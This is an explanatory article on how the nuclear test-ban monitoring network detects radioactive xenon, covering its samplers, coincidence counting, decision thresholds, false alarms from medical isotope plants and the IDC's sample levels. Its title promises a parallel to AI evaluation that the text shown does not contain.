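# Radioactive xenon from medical isotope plants and the categorization of radionuclide detections, with the parallel to AI evaluation

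## Why nuclear test monitoring looks for radioactive xenon

Radioxenon monitoring measures radioactive xenon in the atmosphere, mainly to find out whether anyone has set off a nuclear explosion. Xenon is a noble gas, so it reacts with almost nothing. Its radioactive isotopes form when uranium or plutonium nuclei split, and practically none occur naturally, so their presence in the air indicates a nuclear process somewhere. The word radioxenon covers the four isotopes that matter for this purpose: xenon-131m, xenon-133m, xenon-133 and xenon-135. The International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of stations that states set up to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, samples the air for them continuously. Nuclear power stations, research reactors and plants that make medical isotopes release the same four, and most of the radioxenon that the stations detect comes from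 these sources.

### The treaty and its status in 2026

The treaty opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996. Article I, as reproduced in Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), requires each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, and to prevent them anywhere under its control. The ban applies to explosions of any size, according to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body preparing the treaty's verification. This makes monitoring difficult because even the smallest xenon release from an explosion matters in principle, but many releases are too small to detect.

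The treaty is not in force. It will take effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the negotiating conference and had nuclear power or research reactors at about that time. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Support is close to universal elsewhere. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, and *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) put the number of signatories at 188.

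Meanwhile the CTBTO runs the network provisionally, and the signatories already receive its data. They cannot request an on-site inspection, in which a team searches a suspect area on the ground, until the treaty enters into force. Remote measurements matter more until then, because nobody can follow up a suspicious air sample with a compulsory visit.

In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told reporters in April 2026 that fewer than a dozen tests had taken place since the treaty opened for signature, six of them North Korean, compared with more than 2,000 before. He also said in AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) that the network can detect even a relatively small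 nuclear weapon explosion anywhere in the world. However, detecting an explosion does not by itself show that it was nuclear.

### What seismic signals leave open

The complete IMS will have 321 stations of four kinds. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea, infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air, and radionuclide stations measure radioactive material. The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound records, together called waveform data, help an analyst locate an event and judge whether it was natural or possibly man-made. They do not reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear, according to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*. A large enough underground explosion of conventional explosives shakes the ground in much the same way as a nuclear one, but it does not make fission products, so radioactive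 debris can show that an explosion was nuclear.

Stations detected traces of radioxenon after North Korea's first and third nuclear tests, in 2006 and 2013, but not after its second, in 2009. According to the CTBTO, the seismic evidence alone would have justified an inspection in all three cases. A failure to detect xenon is thus weak evidence that no test took place. The rock may have trapped the gas, or the wind may have carried it away from the stations.

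### Fission products and the four isotopes

When a heavy nucleus splits, it usually leaves two lighter nuclei, called fission products. Most of these are unstable and decay, giving off radiation. According to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring*, this decay releases about a tenth of a nuclear explosion's energy, long after the blast and heat have gone.

Nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay, but a large number of identical nuclei decay at a very regular rate. An isotope's half-life, T, is the time in which half of its nuclei decay, so the fraction left after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T). The becquerel (Bq) is the unit of activity, equal to one decay per second. Concentrations of radioactive xenon in outdoor air are so low that monitoring reports give them in millibecquerels per cubic metre (mBq/m³). At 1 mBq/m³, one nucleus decays in each cubic metre of air about every 17 minutes.

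Activity also depends on the half-life. For a given number of atoms N it equals N × ln 2 / T, so a short-lived isotope produces more decays per atom. One millibecquerel of xenon-133 corresponds to about 650 atoms, and one millibecquerel of xenon-135 to about 47. The price is that xenon-135 soon disappears, as simple arithmetic from the half-lives shows:

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 1 day | Left after 5 days | Left after 10 days |
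|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 88% | 51% | 26% |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 73% | 21% | 4% |
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 16% | 0.01% | practically none |

(The letter m stands for metastable: the nucleus holds extra energy for a while before it drops to its ordinary state. The table ignores fresh xenon that other fission products add as they decay, which matters in the first days after an explosion.)

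These half-lives suit the purpose fairly well. Liu, Kunkle and colleagues (2024) at the CTBTO note in *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* that a plume may take one to a few days to reach a station. An isotope with a half-life of minutes would have decayed by then. One with a half-life of many years would build up in the atmosphere from decades of nuclear industry, and a fresh release would hardly stand out against it. Xenon-135 is the marginal case, since a station close to and downwind of the source may detect some, but a distant one generally will not.

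### Why xenon escapes when particles do not

A nuclear explosion in the open air releases solid fission products that stick to dust, and the wind carries them over great distances to places where filters can catch them. Shallow underground and underwater explosions also release some radioactive particles. A state that wants to hide a test, or just to avoid contaminating its own territory, therefore buries the device deep enough for the rock to contain the debris. A well-contained explosion releases no particles.

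Xenon is harder to contain because it forms no compounds with the surrounding material and does not attach to dust, so it remains a gas in the cavity left by the explosion. Some of it can then seep through cracks and porous rock to the surface, where the wind picks it up, and stations thousands of kilometres away may detect it. How much escapes, and when, depends on the geology, the depth and the quality of the sealing. The gas keeps decaying underground, so a slow leak releases less xenon than a fast one, with different proportions of each isotope. If a leak starts ten days after the explosion, nearly all of the xenon-133m has decayed and too little xenon-135 remains to be useful.

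### The stations and the data centre

The treaty's Protocol, reproduced on the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* page, provides for 80 radionuclide stations. All 80 monitor particles, and 40 are also to measure noble gases from the day the treaty enters into force. *Radionuclide measurements of the international monitoring system* (Goodwin, Davies and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the network as 120 sensors at 80 locations. Under the Protocol, the member states will also consider, at a later session, a plan for monitoring noble gases throughout the network.

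The xenon part of the network is still incomplete. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 73 of the 80 radionuclide stations as meeting its technical and operational requirements, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but it had installed only 32 of the 40 noble gas systems and certified 26. It certified the first of these, at Charlottesville in Virginia, in August 2010, and has averaged fewer than two a year since. Sixteen laboratories re-measure samples from the stations, of which five are certified for noble gas and 14 for particles. In 2024 the certified xenon systems delivered 87 per cent of their data, compared with 96 per cent for the particle stations. Radionuclide monitoring depends on the wind to carry material to the instrument, so each missing or idle system makes it more likely that a plume will go undetected.

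All stations send their measurements to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Software analyses each measurement, human analysts review and correct the result, and the IDC distributes both the raw data and its own reports to states. The Protocol also has the IDC screen events in general, marking those that look like natural phenomena or "non-nuclear, man-made phenomena". That wording fits earthquakes and quarry blasts, but it fits reactors and isotope plants less well, because their xenon is man-made and nuclear but does not come from an explosion.

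States, not the IDC, judge whether a test took place. The IDC's products are, in the words of the Protocol, "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event". States have a right to the raw data as well as the reports, so a government that distrusts the IDC's analysis can do its own. It can also ask the IDC to apply that government's screening criteria to the standard products, or request expert help in tracing the source of an event. The result of that help counts as the requesting state's product, though every other party may see it. Two governments may in good faith interpret the same sample differently, and the IDC does not overrule either of them in its reports.

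### The same isotopes from lawful plants

Fission makes these isotopes in both bombs and reactors. The most troublesome sources for the monitoring network are plants that irradiate uranium to extract molybdenum-99 for medical imaging, because they release xenon soon after it forms. These releases are legal. The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not regulate xenon emissions, and the CTBTO's information office told The Wire Science that it has no provisions for approving reactors or other nuclear facilities. Isotope producers' commitments to the CTBTO about their releases are voluntary. A plant's xenon can resemble a test's closely enough to raise suspicion when there was no test, and it can also mask the fainter xenon from a real one. Liu and colleagues describe this masking and attribute most of the radioactivity that the stations measure to civil facilities.

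### Three questions and two kinds of error

Analysts ask up to three questions about each xenon sample: whether it contains any xenon, whether the amount is unusual for the station, and whether the xenon came from an explosion. Liu and colleagues frame each question as a statistical test, with a default assumption (the null hypothesis) that stands unless the measurement would be improbable under it.

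To decide whether xenon is present, the analyst starts by assuming that the detector has recorded only its own background, and drops that assumption if the net number of counts exceeds a set value, the decision threshold. To decide whether the amount is unusual, the analyst starts by assuming that it reflects the station's normal radioxenon background, which the IDC works out from earlier samples, such as those of the past 365 days. The IDC records the answers to these two questions as a level for each sample. To judge whether the xenon came from an explosion, the analyst compares the isotopes with one another, starting from the assumption that a nuclear facility released them.

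Monitoring has to answer whether xenon is present, whether the detection is anomalous, and whether the xenon came from an explosion. A false alarm is a wrong "yes" to any of these questions, and a missed detection is a wrong "no". For a given measurement, moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only better data or better knowledge of the background can reduce both. It helps to keep track of which question was answered wrongly. If a station detects xenon from an isotope plant, the detection is correct, and it becomes a false alarm only if someone attributes the xenon to an explosion.

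The choice of default matters because the method limits only one of the two errors. If the default is a civil facility, the analyst limits how often plant xenon is mistaken for a nuclear test. If the default is an explosion, the analyst limits how often a real nuclear test is dismissed as harmless, but not how many harmless samples remain under suspicion. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues formulate the general statistical test with civil release as the null hypothesis, but describe the existing warning flags in IDC reports as if an explosion were the null hypothesis. An error rate quoted for the last of the three questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which null hypothesis was used.

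False alarms are especially troublesome because nuclear tests are rare. Around 2013 the CTBTO reported that the network produced about 18,000 xenon samples a year. If none of them contained anything from a test, a screening method with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would still flag about 900 a year, whereas there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions in three decades. Almost every alarm would be false even if the method never missed a test. Raising the threshold enough to make the alarms manageable would discard the weakest signals first, and a well-contained test produces a weak signal.

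A station that is often downwind of an isotope plant regularly records high xenon levels, so a reading there has to be even higher to count as unusual, and a modest amount of xenon from a test can pass as normal. Liu and colleagues therefore compare isotopes in samples with normal amounts of xenon as well as in those with unusual amounts.

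## How a station turns air into a measured xenon concentration

A xenon station pumps air over charcoal for 6 to 24 hours, purifies the xenon that the charcoal retains, and counts its radioactive decays for several hours. It sends the resulting spectrum to the IDC, where software calculates how much of each isotope a cubic metre of the air contained. Most samples hold so little radioxenon that the detector records only a few dozen counts or fewer, so the software's subtractions affect the result nearly as much as the recorded counts.

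### From outdoor air to purified xenon

A cubic metre of air contains 0.087 cubic centimetres of xenon, practically all of it stable. *Ten Years of Development of Equipment for Measurement of Atmospheric Radioactive Xenon*, by Auer, Kumberg and colleagues, describes how the stations extract it. Activated charcoal holds xenon more strongly than it holds the main gases in air, and it holds more when cold. The Russian system ARIX therefore cools its charcoal to below −100 °C. The Swedish system SAUNA uses more charcoal and cools it only to about −5 °C, mainly to remove moisture. The French system SPALAX first passes the air through a membrane that raises the xenon content more than tenfold, so it needs no cooling.

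The system next heats the charcoal to 250–300 °C, flushes the xenon out with helium or nitrogen, and sends it through further traps that remove water, carbon dioxide and radon. Radon, a natural radioactive gas, is the most troublesome of these because outdoor air typically contains about 10 becquerels of it per cubic metre, ten thousand times as much as 1 mBq/m³ of xenon. Its half-life of 3.8 days is also long enough for it to survive the processing. The traps reduce it by a factor of about 100,000, which leaves the equivalent of 0.1 mBq/m³. This is close to the smallest xenon concentrations that a station can detect, so the software has to account for the remaining radon.

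Each system calculates the air volume from the stable xenon in the counting cell, because a flow meter measures how much air the pump moved but not how much of its xenon reached the detector. SPALAX, for example, draws in at least 360 cubic metres of air a day but collects the xenon from only 50 to 75. A cubic metre of air contains 0.087 cubic centimetres of xenon, so the system divides the measured xenon volume by 0.087, and 1.2 cubic centimetres of xenon corresponds to about 14 cubic metres of air.

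The stable xenon measurement is uncertain by 10 to 15 per cent. When a German laboratory re-measured 37 archived SPALAX samples from the station at Schauinsland, in the Black Forest, it obtained xenon-133 concentrations about a fifth lower than the station had. Auer and colleagues think the stable xenon measurement is the most likely cause of the difference. An error in it changes the measured concentrations of all four radioactive isotopes by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio of any two.

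### Gamma spectrometry and coincidence counting

Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Xenon-133 emits an 81 keV gamma ray in 37 per cent of its decays, and xenon-135 emits a 250 keV gamma ray in 90 per cent. In gamma spectrometry, a detector records the energy of each gamma ray, and software plots how many were detected at each energy. An isotope appears as a peak at its characteristic energy, and the area of the peak shows how much of the isotope is present.

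The original SPALAX works this way, using a germanium crystal that separates energies very finely. It is less sensitive to the metastable isotopes because xenon-133m emits its 233 keV gamma ray in only 10 per cent of decays and xenon-131m emits its 164 keV gamma ray in only 2 per cent. From gamma peaks alone, the Schauinsland instrument could detect 10 mBq of xenon-133 in a sample but needed 600 mBq of xenon-131m.

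The other systems also detect the electron that nearly every decay releases. This electron may be a beta particle from the nucleus, which can have any energy up to a maximum, or a conversion electron, which an excited nucleus ejects from the atom with a fixed energy instead of emitting a gamma ray. In SAUNA, the xenon fills a hollow plastic cell that detects electrons, and a sodium iodide crystal around the cell detects gamma rays and X-rays. The system keeps only coincidences, which are events in which both detectors respond at almost the same time.

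A stray gamma ray from the surroundings usually triggers only the crystal, so coincidence counting removes most of the background. Auer and colleagues give a typical background rate of 0.001 counts per second in the energy range around the main xenon-133 line, and a detection limit below 10 mBq for all four isotopes. But sodium iodide and plastic measure energy much less precisely than germanium, and the plastic absorbs some of the xenon.

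### The systems in use

Policymakers at the CTBTO set minimum requirements for the equipment: at least 10 cubic metres of air per sample, no more than 24 hours of collection, a report within 48 hours of the start of sampling, and an MDC of 1 mBq/m³ for xenon-133. (The minimum detectable concentration, or MDC, is the lowest concentration that a measurement would detect with a stated probability, usually 95 per cent.)

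Auer and colleagues explain the last figure. An underground explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT may release about 10¹⁴ Bq of xenon-133, which the air dilutes by a factor of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ over the 1,000 kilometres or so to the nearest station. That leaves a concentration between 0.1 and 1,000 mBq/m³. A system that just meets the requirement would detect all but the lowest concentrations in this range.

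Current systems are more sensitive than that. Some of the figures below come from manufacturers. Those for SAUNA are from Berglund's *Next generation of SAUNA systems* and a conference poster by Karlsson, those for the American system are from Teledyne Brown Engineering's *Xenon International*, and those for the newer French system are from Cegelec Defense's *SPALAX NG* (2023).

| System | Collection time | Counting method | MDC for xenon-133 (mBq/m³) | Source |
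|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPALAX (France) | 24 h | Gamma spectrometry, germanium | 0.2–0.6 | Auer and colleagues |
| ARIX (Russia) | 12 h | Beta-gamma coincidence | 0.2–0.3 | Auer and colleagues |
| SAUNA II (Sweden) | 12 h | Beta-gamma coincidence, plastic and sodium iodide | 0.25 | Berglund |
| SAUNA III (Sweden) | 6 h | Beta-gamma coincidence, plastic and sodium iodide | 0.2 | Karlsson |
| Xenon International (United States) | 6 h | Beta-gamma coincidence, four detectors | 0.15 | Teledyne Brown Engineering |
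| SPALAX NG (France) | 8 h | Beta-gamma coincidence, silicon and germanium | 0.2 | Cegelec Defense |

Russia's newer system is called MIKS. The newer designs collect for a shorter time without losing sensitivity, partly because they process more air. SAUNA III takes in 40 cubic metres every six hours (Aldener, Axelsson and colleagues, 2023, *SAUNA III*). Xenon International counts each sample for 12 hours but finishes a new one every six, so it needs several detectors. Xenon-135 is generally harder to detect because so much of it decays before it can be measured. Its minimum detectable concentration is 0.7 mBq/m³ in SAUNA II, 0.5 in Xenon International and 0.35 in SAUNA III, though Cegelec Defense claims 0.2 for all four isotopes.

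Performance in the field can fall short of the specification. Ringbom, Aldener and colleagues ran a SAUNA II and a SAUNA III side by side in Stockholm from February to June 2017 (*An intercomparison experiment between a SAUNA III and a SAUNA II system*). The average MDC for xenon-133 was 0.39 mBq/m³ for SAUNA II and 0.22 for SAUNA III, compared with 0.25 and 0.15 in Berglund's specification. Damaged fuel at the Forsmark nuclear power station, 110 kilometres away, was releasing unusual amounts of xenon that spring. This probably explains part of the gap for some isotopes, since a large amount of one isotope makes the others harder to measure.

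The newer system detected xenon-131m in 24 per cent of its samples and the older one in 15 per cent. The newer system's six-hour samples also showed rises and falls within a plume, which the older system's 12-hour samples had averaged out.

A sensitive system at a station near many nuclear facilities will detect radioxenon in most samples. Brander, Baur and colleagues (2022) tested the Xenon International system at Schauinsland for six months and detected radioxenon in 473 of 719 samples.

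### Why xenon-131m and xenon-133m are hard to separate

When a metastable nucleus ejects an inner electron, another electron fills the gap and the atom emits an X-ray whose energy depends on the chemical element. Xenon-131m and xenon-133m are both xenon, so they emit identical X-rays, between 29.5 and 34.6 keV. These X-rays accompany more than half of all decays of either isotope, whereas the gamma rays that would distinguish the two are rare.

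The ejected electrons have different energies, 129 keV for xenon-131m and 199 keV for xenon-133m. The network requires its detectors to resolve electron energies to within 40 keV at 129 keV, so a coincidence system can separate the two isotopes when nothing else is present. Usually xenon-133 is present too. It emits X-rays of about 31 keV together with electrons of a wide range of energies, and some of its events fall in the same part of the spectrum as those of the metastable isotopes. In the Schauinsland data from 2004 to 2008, the other three isotopes together had less than a tenth of the activity of xenon-133. SPALAX detected xenon-133 in all but two of 995 samples, but detected all four isotopes in only 10.

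A germanium detector without an electron detector must use the weak gamma lines to divide the X-rays among the isotopes. *Is there a potential for further enhancing IDC spectrum analysis methods*, by Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues, describes how the IDC does this for SPALAX. The software solves A·X = B by least squares, where B is the counts in four gamma regions and one X-ray region, X is each isotope's unknown contribution, and A is a table of how strongly each isotope shows up in each region. If a random bump near 233 keV leads the fit to assign too many X-rays to xenon-133m, too few remain for xenon-131m. This has occasionally given the IDC a false detection of xenon-133m together with a negative amount of xenon-131m.

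Since 2017, analysts have been able to check the fit with alternative software. It can attribute the whole X-ray peak to each isotope in turn, which gives an upper limit for each. If one isotope's gamma line is visible, the software can calculate that isotope's share of the X-rays and assign the rest to the other.

### From a spectrum to net counts

To interpret a spectrum, software needs a calibration that relates each detector channel to an energy and each count to a number of decays. For SAUNA, technicians inject known samples of xenon-131m and xenon-133. They apply the efficiencies measured with these samples to xenon-133m as well, and use computer simulation for xenon-135. Xenon International uses samples of all four isotopes.

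Coincidence counting can also supply its own calibration if the electron detector surrounds the gas completely. Suppose D nuclei decay and the two detectors respond with probabilities ε_β and ε_γ. The electron detector then records D·ε_β counts, and the two detectors together record D·ε_β·ε_γ coincidences. Dividing the coincidences by the electron counts gives ε_γ without knowing D.

A coincidence spectrum is a map, with electron energy along one axis and gamma or X-ray energy along the other. Instead of searching it for peaks, the IDC adds up the counts in fixed rectangles, or regions of interest, where each isotope should appear. For each region it calculates

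N = G − B − I − M

where N is the net count, G the total count in the region, B the detector's own background, I the interference from radon and other xenon isotopes, and M the memory, meaning counts from gas left by the previous sample.

The software subtracts interference from high energies to low, starting with radon. Radon decays into lead-214, which emits X-rays of 75 to 90 keV, on either side of the main xenon-133 line, and a gamma ray of 352 keV, well clear of the main xenon lines. The software uses the count at 352 keV to estimate how much radon is present, and the calibration to work out how many counts that radon adds to the xenon regions. It subtracts those counts, then the counts that xenon-135 and xenon-133 add to lower-energy regions. It therefore calculates the metastable isotopes after several subtractions, each with its own uncertainty.

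Xenon diffuses into the plastic cell, and some remains after the cell is emptied, an effect called memory. Auer and colleagues put it at around 5 per cent of the previous sample for the cells of 2010, while Kalinowski and colleagues cite 0.02 per cent for one later detector. SAUNA counts the emptied cell before each new sample so that the software can subtract what remains. SPALAX NG has silicon detectors, which do not retain xenon. Subtraction removes the average effect of memory but leaves its random variation, so a system is less sensitive just after a strong sample. A plume from an isotope plant can therefore interfere with the sample that contains it and, in a plastic cell, with the next one.

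The way interference is subtracted affects how often the software reports xenon that is not there. The IDC used to subtract interference only when the interfering signal was strong enough to count as a detection, so weak signals from undetected radon stayed in the xenon regions. Mulunda, Gheddou and colleagues, in *Statistical Analysis to advance common understanding on SAUNA false positives hypothesis*, reprocessed about 12,500 samples from seven stations, always subtracting the interference. The detection rate for xenon-133 did not change. For the other isotopes, the results of samples without a detection came closer to the symmetrical bell curve that random noise should produce. The IDC adopted the change in 2018, and Kalinowski and colleagues report that it reduced detections of the metastable isotopes.

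Always subtracting memory has its own drawback, because it can add counts to the sample. This happens when the emptied cell by chance records fewer counts than the normal background, which makes the memory negative. Kalinowski and colleagues compared 967 pairs of measurements from a detector at Takasaki in Japan. The software reported more metastable xenon when it always subtracted the memory than when it ignored it. The detection rate fell sharply when they stopped allowing negative net counts.

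### The decision threshold and the MDC

The IDC sets the decision threshold, L_C, so that random counts alone exceed it in only 5 per cent of samples without xenon:

L_C = 1.645 × √(B + u²)

Here u is the uncertainty of the background estimate, and a normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 per cent of the time. If the background estimate is as uncertain as a single measurement of the background, u² equals B and the formula becomes 1.645 × √(2B). In the main xenon-133 region of a SAUNA III detector, Kalinowski and colleagues found an average background of 26.5 counts, which gives a threshold of about 12 net counts. A background of 2 counts gives a threshold of 3.3, and the SPALAX NG software never uses a lower one. Interference and memory add terms under the square root, so a large amount of xenon-133 raises the threshold for xenon-131m and xenon-133m.

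A sample whose expected net count equals L_C has only an even chance of exceeding it. A signal must be about twice as large to be detected 95 per cent of the time, and the MDC is this larger value expressed as a concentration. Analysts use the MDC to state in advance what a measurement could find, and the decision threshold to judge the result afterwards. Kalinowski and colleagues warn that an analyst who compares a result with the MDC will too often conclude that no xenon is present. However, a result at the decision threshold has an uncertainty of about 60 per cent, compared with 30 per cent at the MDC.

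The 5 per cent applies to each isotope. If the four tests were independent, nearly one in five samples of air containing none of the four isotopes would still produce a detection of at least one. The actual rate may be higher, because Kalinowski and colleagues conclude that the thresholds tend to be too low when counts are few. A lone detection of a metastable isotope just above its threshold is therefore weak evidence that the isotope was in the air.

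### From the sample back to the air

Xenon decays while the station is still collecting it. Liu and colleagues give the activity A in the sample at the end of collection as

A = C·V·(1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ)

where C is the concentration in the air, V the air volume, τ the collection time, and λ the decay constant, equal to ln 2 divided by the half-life. Xenon that arrived a time s before the end has decayed to a fraction e^(−λs) of its original activity. The last factor in the formula is the average of that fraction over the whole collection.

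Suppose the air contains 1 mBq/m³ each of xenon-133 and xenon-135, and SAUNA II collects 14 cubic metres in 12 hours. For xenon-133, λτ is 0.066 and the factor is 0.97, so the sample contains 13.5 mBq. For xenon-135, λτ is 0.91 and the factor is 0.66, so the sample contains 9.2 mBq. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 is 1 in the air but only 0.68 in the sample. It would be 0.82 after a six-hour collection and 0.49 after 24 hours. Anyone who compares ratios from different systems without this correction will see differences that come from the equipment.

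The IDC corrects for this by dividing each activity by its own factor. This assumes that the concentration stayed constant throughout the collection, but in a real plume it varies. If all the xenon in the example arrived in the first two hours, the xenon-135 had longer to decay than the formula assumes, and the calculated ratio is about 32 per cent too low. The ratio is about 38 per cent too high if the xenon all arrived in the last two hours. An analyst cannot tell from a single 12-hour sample when the xenon arrived, so shorter collection times help with ratios as well as with locating the source.

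The detector does not measure A directly either. The number of counts it records is

N = A·ε·b·e^(−λp)·(1 − e^(−λm))/λ

where ε is the detection efficiency, b the fraction of decays with the right emissions, p the time between collection and counting, and m the counting time. The software solves the two equations for C, and the same conversion turns a limit in counts into an MDC.

In the example, 13.5 mBq of xenon-133 produces about 530 decays in the 11 hours that SAUNA II counts. About 200 of these emit the 81 keV gamma ray together with a beta particle, and the detectors miss some of those. At 0.25 mBq/m³, the MDC in the specification, there are only about 50 such decays. Xenon-135 is harder to measure because SAUNA II's 30-hour cycle leaves up to seven hours for purification and other handling, and about two-fifths of the xenon-135 can decay in that time.

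### The parallel analysis of particulate filters

The equipment for particles is simpler. A pump draws air through a filter for a day, the filter sits for another day while short-lived natural radioactivity decays, and a germanium detector then measures its radiation for a third day. The IDC checks the spectrum for 84 nuclides, which include fission products and activation products. Activation products form when neutrons from an explosion strike the surrounding material.

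The core of this analysis is a peak search. The software moves a window 1.25 times as wide as a normal peak along the spectrum, averages the counts inside it, and estimates the smooth baseline B beneath. It marks a peak wherever the average exceeds B + k·√(B/(1.25·R)), where R is the width of a peak in channels. According to Stasic and Laban, in *Results of the Automated and Interactive Radionuclide Reports comparison*, the IDC sets k at 4.26, which corresponds to a false alarm risk of 0.001 per cent. Because a spectrum has thousands of channels, the 5 per cent risk used for xenon would fill it with false peaks. The software then matches the peaks to a library of nuclides.

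In *The radionuclide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation*, Matthews and Schulze reproduce a complete report from a station in New Zealand for the last day of 2000. The station filtered 19,720 cubic metres of air in just under 24 hours. The software found 27 peaks and matched 24 of them to nuclides, all natural. The MDC for barium-140, a typical fission product, was 5.3 microbecquerels per cubic metre, about a fortieth of a good xenon MDC. Much of the difference arises because the station filtered more than a thousand times as much air as SAUNA II processes.

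### What analysts change

The software's results go into an Automatic Radionuclide Report, and the analyst's corrected version becomes the Reviewed Radionuclide Report. Each report also includes the level assigned to the sample. The review section of the New Zealand report lists quality checks on the air flow, the MDC for barium-140, the width of a known peak and the stability of the energy scale. It also has entries for peaks the analyst added, deleted or modified, nuclides that entered or left the list, and any resulting change in concentration, though in that case the analyst changed nothing.

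Analysts used to have far more to correct. *Enhancements to the CTBTO IDC radionuclide processing pipeline for particulate samples* (Gheddou, Kalinowski and Tomuta, 2017) reports 11,000 false peaks and 33,500 false nuclide identifications in the automatic results for some 20,000 samples from 2014. One cause was that the library identified silver-106m by a line at 511.85 keV, very close to the 511 keV peak that positrons produce when they meet electrons.

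The software falsely identified technetium-99m, a decay product of molybdenum-99, about 5,000 times. Technetium's line at 140.5 keV is close to one at 139.7 keV from germanium-75m, which cosmic-ray neutrons create inside the detector. Germanium activation also produces a peak of similar size at 198 keV, so the software now checks for that peak before it reports technetium. This check cut the false identifications by about 85 per cent, but analysts confirmed technetium in only 22 of the 597 spectra that remained.

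By 2017 these and other changes had reduced false positives in the automatic particulate results by about 70 per cent. The share of samples, particulate and xenon combined, that kept their automatic category after human review rose from about 40 per cent to about 80 per cent.

In a more recent test, Stasic and Laban compared both kinds of report with those of national data centres, using 214 particulate samples from a CTBTO exercise in September 2024. They treated a nuclide as present if at least half of the national reports for that sample identified it. The IDC's automatic reports identified 13 of 34 such nuclides, or 38 per cent, against a target of 95 per cent. Its reviewed reports identified 13 of 13. The rate rose because the number of nuclides to be found fell from 34 to 13, not because analysts recovered 21 that the software had missed. The number apparently fell because the national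 centres' reviewed reports contained fewer nuclides than their automatic ones.

There were 98 false positives in the automatic reports and 62 in the reviewed ones. Stasic and Laban express these as 0.6 and 0.4 per cent of all the nuclides that the software could have reported in all the samples, but they are 88 and 83 per cent of the relevant nuclides that the IDC did report. Some of them may be real, since the IDC and the national centres use different thresholds and nobody knows what the filters contained. Stasic and Laban suggest repeating the comparison with synthetic spectra, whose contents would be known.

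## How the data centre sorts samples into levels

After calculating what a sample contains, the IDC assigns it a level, first automatically and again once an analyst has reviewed the spectrum. Particulate samples receive a level from 1 to 5. Xenon samples receive Level A, B or C, depending on what is normal at the station. The levels help analysts and governments choose which of many thousands of samples to examine first.

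### The five particulate levels

The particulate scheme depends mainly on which nuclides are on the filter. The table follows the CTBTO's outline and takes the exact rule for level 5 from Gheddou and colleagues.

| Level | What the filter contains |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nuclides from natural sources |
| 3 | Artificial nuclides that the station typically observes |
| 4 | Nuclides relevant to the treaty, but not the combination that level 5 requires |
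| 5 | Several relevant nuclides at anomalously high concentrations, at least one of them a fission product |

Fission makes many nuclides at once, so debris from an explosion should leave more than one on the filter. A sample with only one relevant nuclide at an unusual concentration would not reach level 5, and neither would a sample with several activation products but no fission product.

Level 3 covers emissions from power plants and hospitals, as well as old contamination. Some European stations still measure nuclides from the 1986 Chornobyl accident. Typical detections differ greatly between stations. Of the 22 technetium-99m detections that analysts confirmed after the IDC improved its software, 18 came from one station in Argentina and the other four from one in Russia.

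### Levels A, B and C

Sorting by nuclide works less well for xenon, because civil plants release all four isotopes. The xenon scheme therefore depends mainly on the amount:

- Level A: the station detected no radioxenon.
- Level B: it detected radioxenon at a concentration typical for the station.
- Level C: it detected radioxenon at a concentration not typical for the station.

The IDC has sorted xenon samples this way since August 2012, according to Nikkinen (2013) of the CTBTO. The decision threshold, which depends on the detector, separates Level A from Level B. The boundary between B and C depends on the station's history.

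The states chose this simple scheme deliberately. In *Capability to detect and categorise real and hypothetical atmospheric concentrations of radioxenon*, a thesis written partly at the CTBTO, Postelt (2012) recounts that the policy-making Working Group B preferred three levels in 2001 and again in 2011. The group rejected a five-level scheme, which included isotope ratios, as too complex. The IDC instead reports ratios as warning flags beside the level.

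In Postelt's own algorithm, whose first three levels follow the approved scheme, an unusual concentration of xenon-133, xenon-133m or xenon-135 raises a sample to the third level, but an unusual concentration of xenon-131m alone leaves it at the second. Xenon-131m is the least informative of the four and carries a higher risk of memory effects.

### Which samples receive a level

A sample that fails minimum reliability criteria receives no level. Postelt lists five main checks: how long the station collected air, how long it counted the sample, how much xenon it obtained, the MDC for xenon-133, and how quickly it reported the result. The outcome is green for good performance, yellow for medium and red for a sample that misses the minimum. The limits differ between SPALAX and SAUNA.

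These checks matter most for Level A. If a pump fails halfway through sampling, the station collects less xenon and the MDC rises, so the measurement could miss xenon that a normal one would have detected. Labelling that sample "no xenon detected" would be true but misleading. Unreliable values would also distort the station's history, which the IDC uses to calculate the threshold between Levels B and C.

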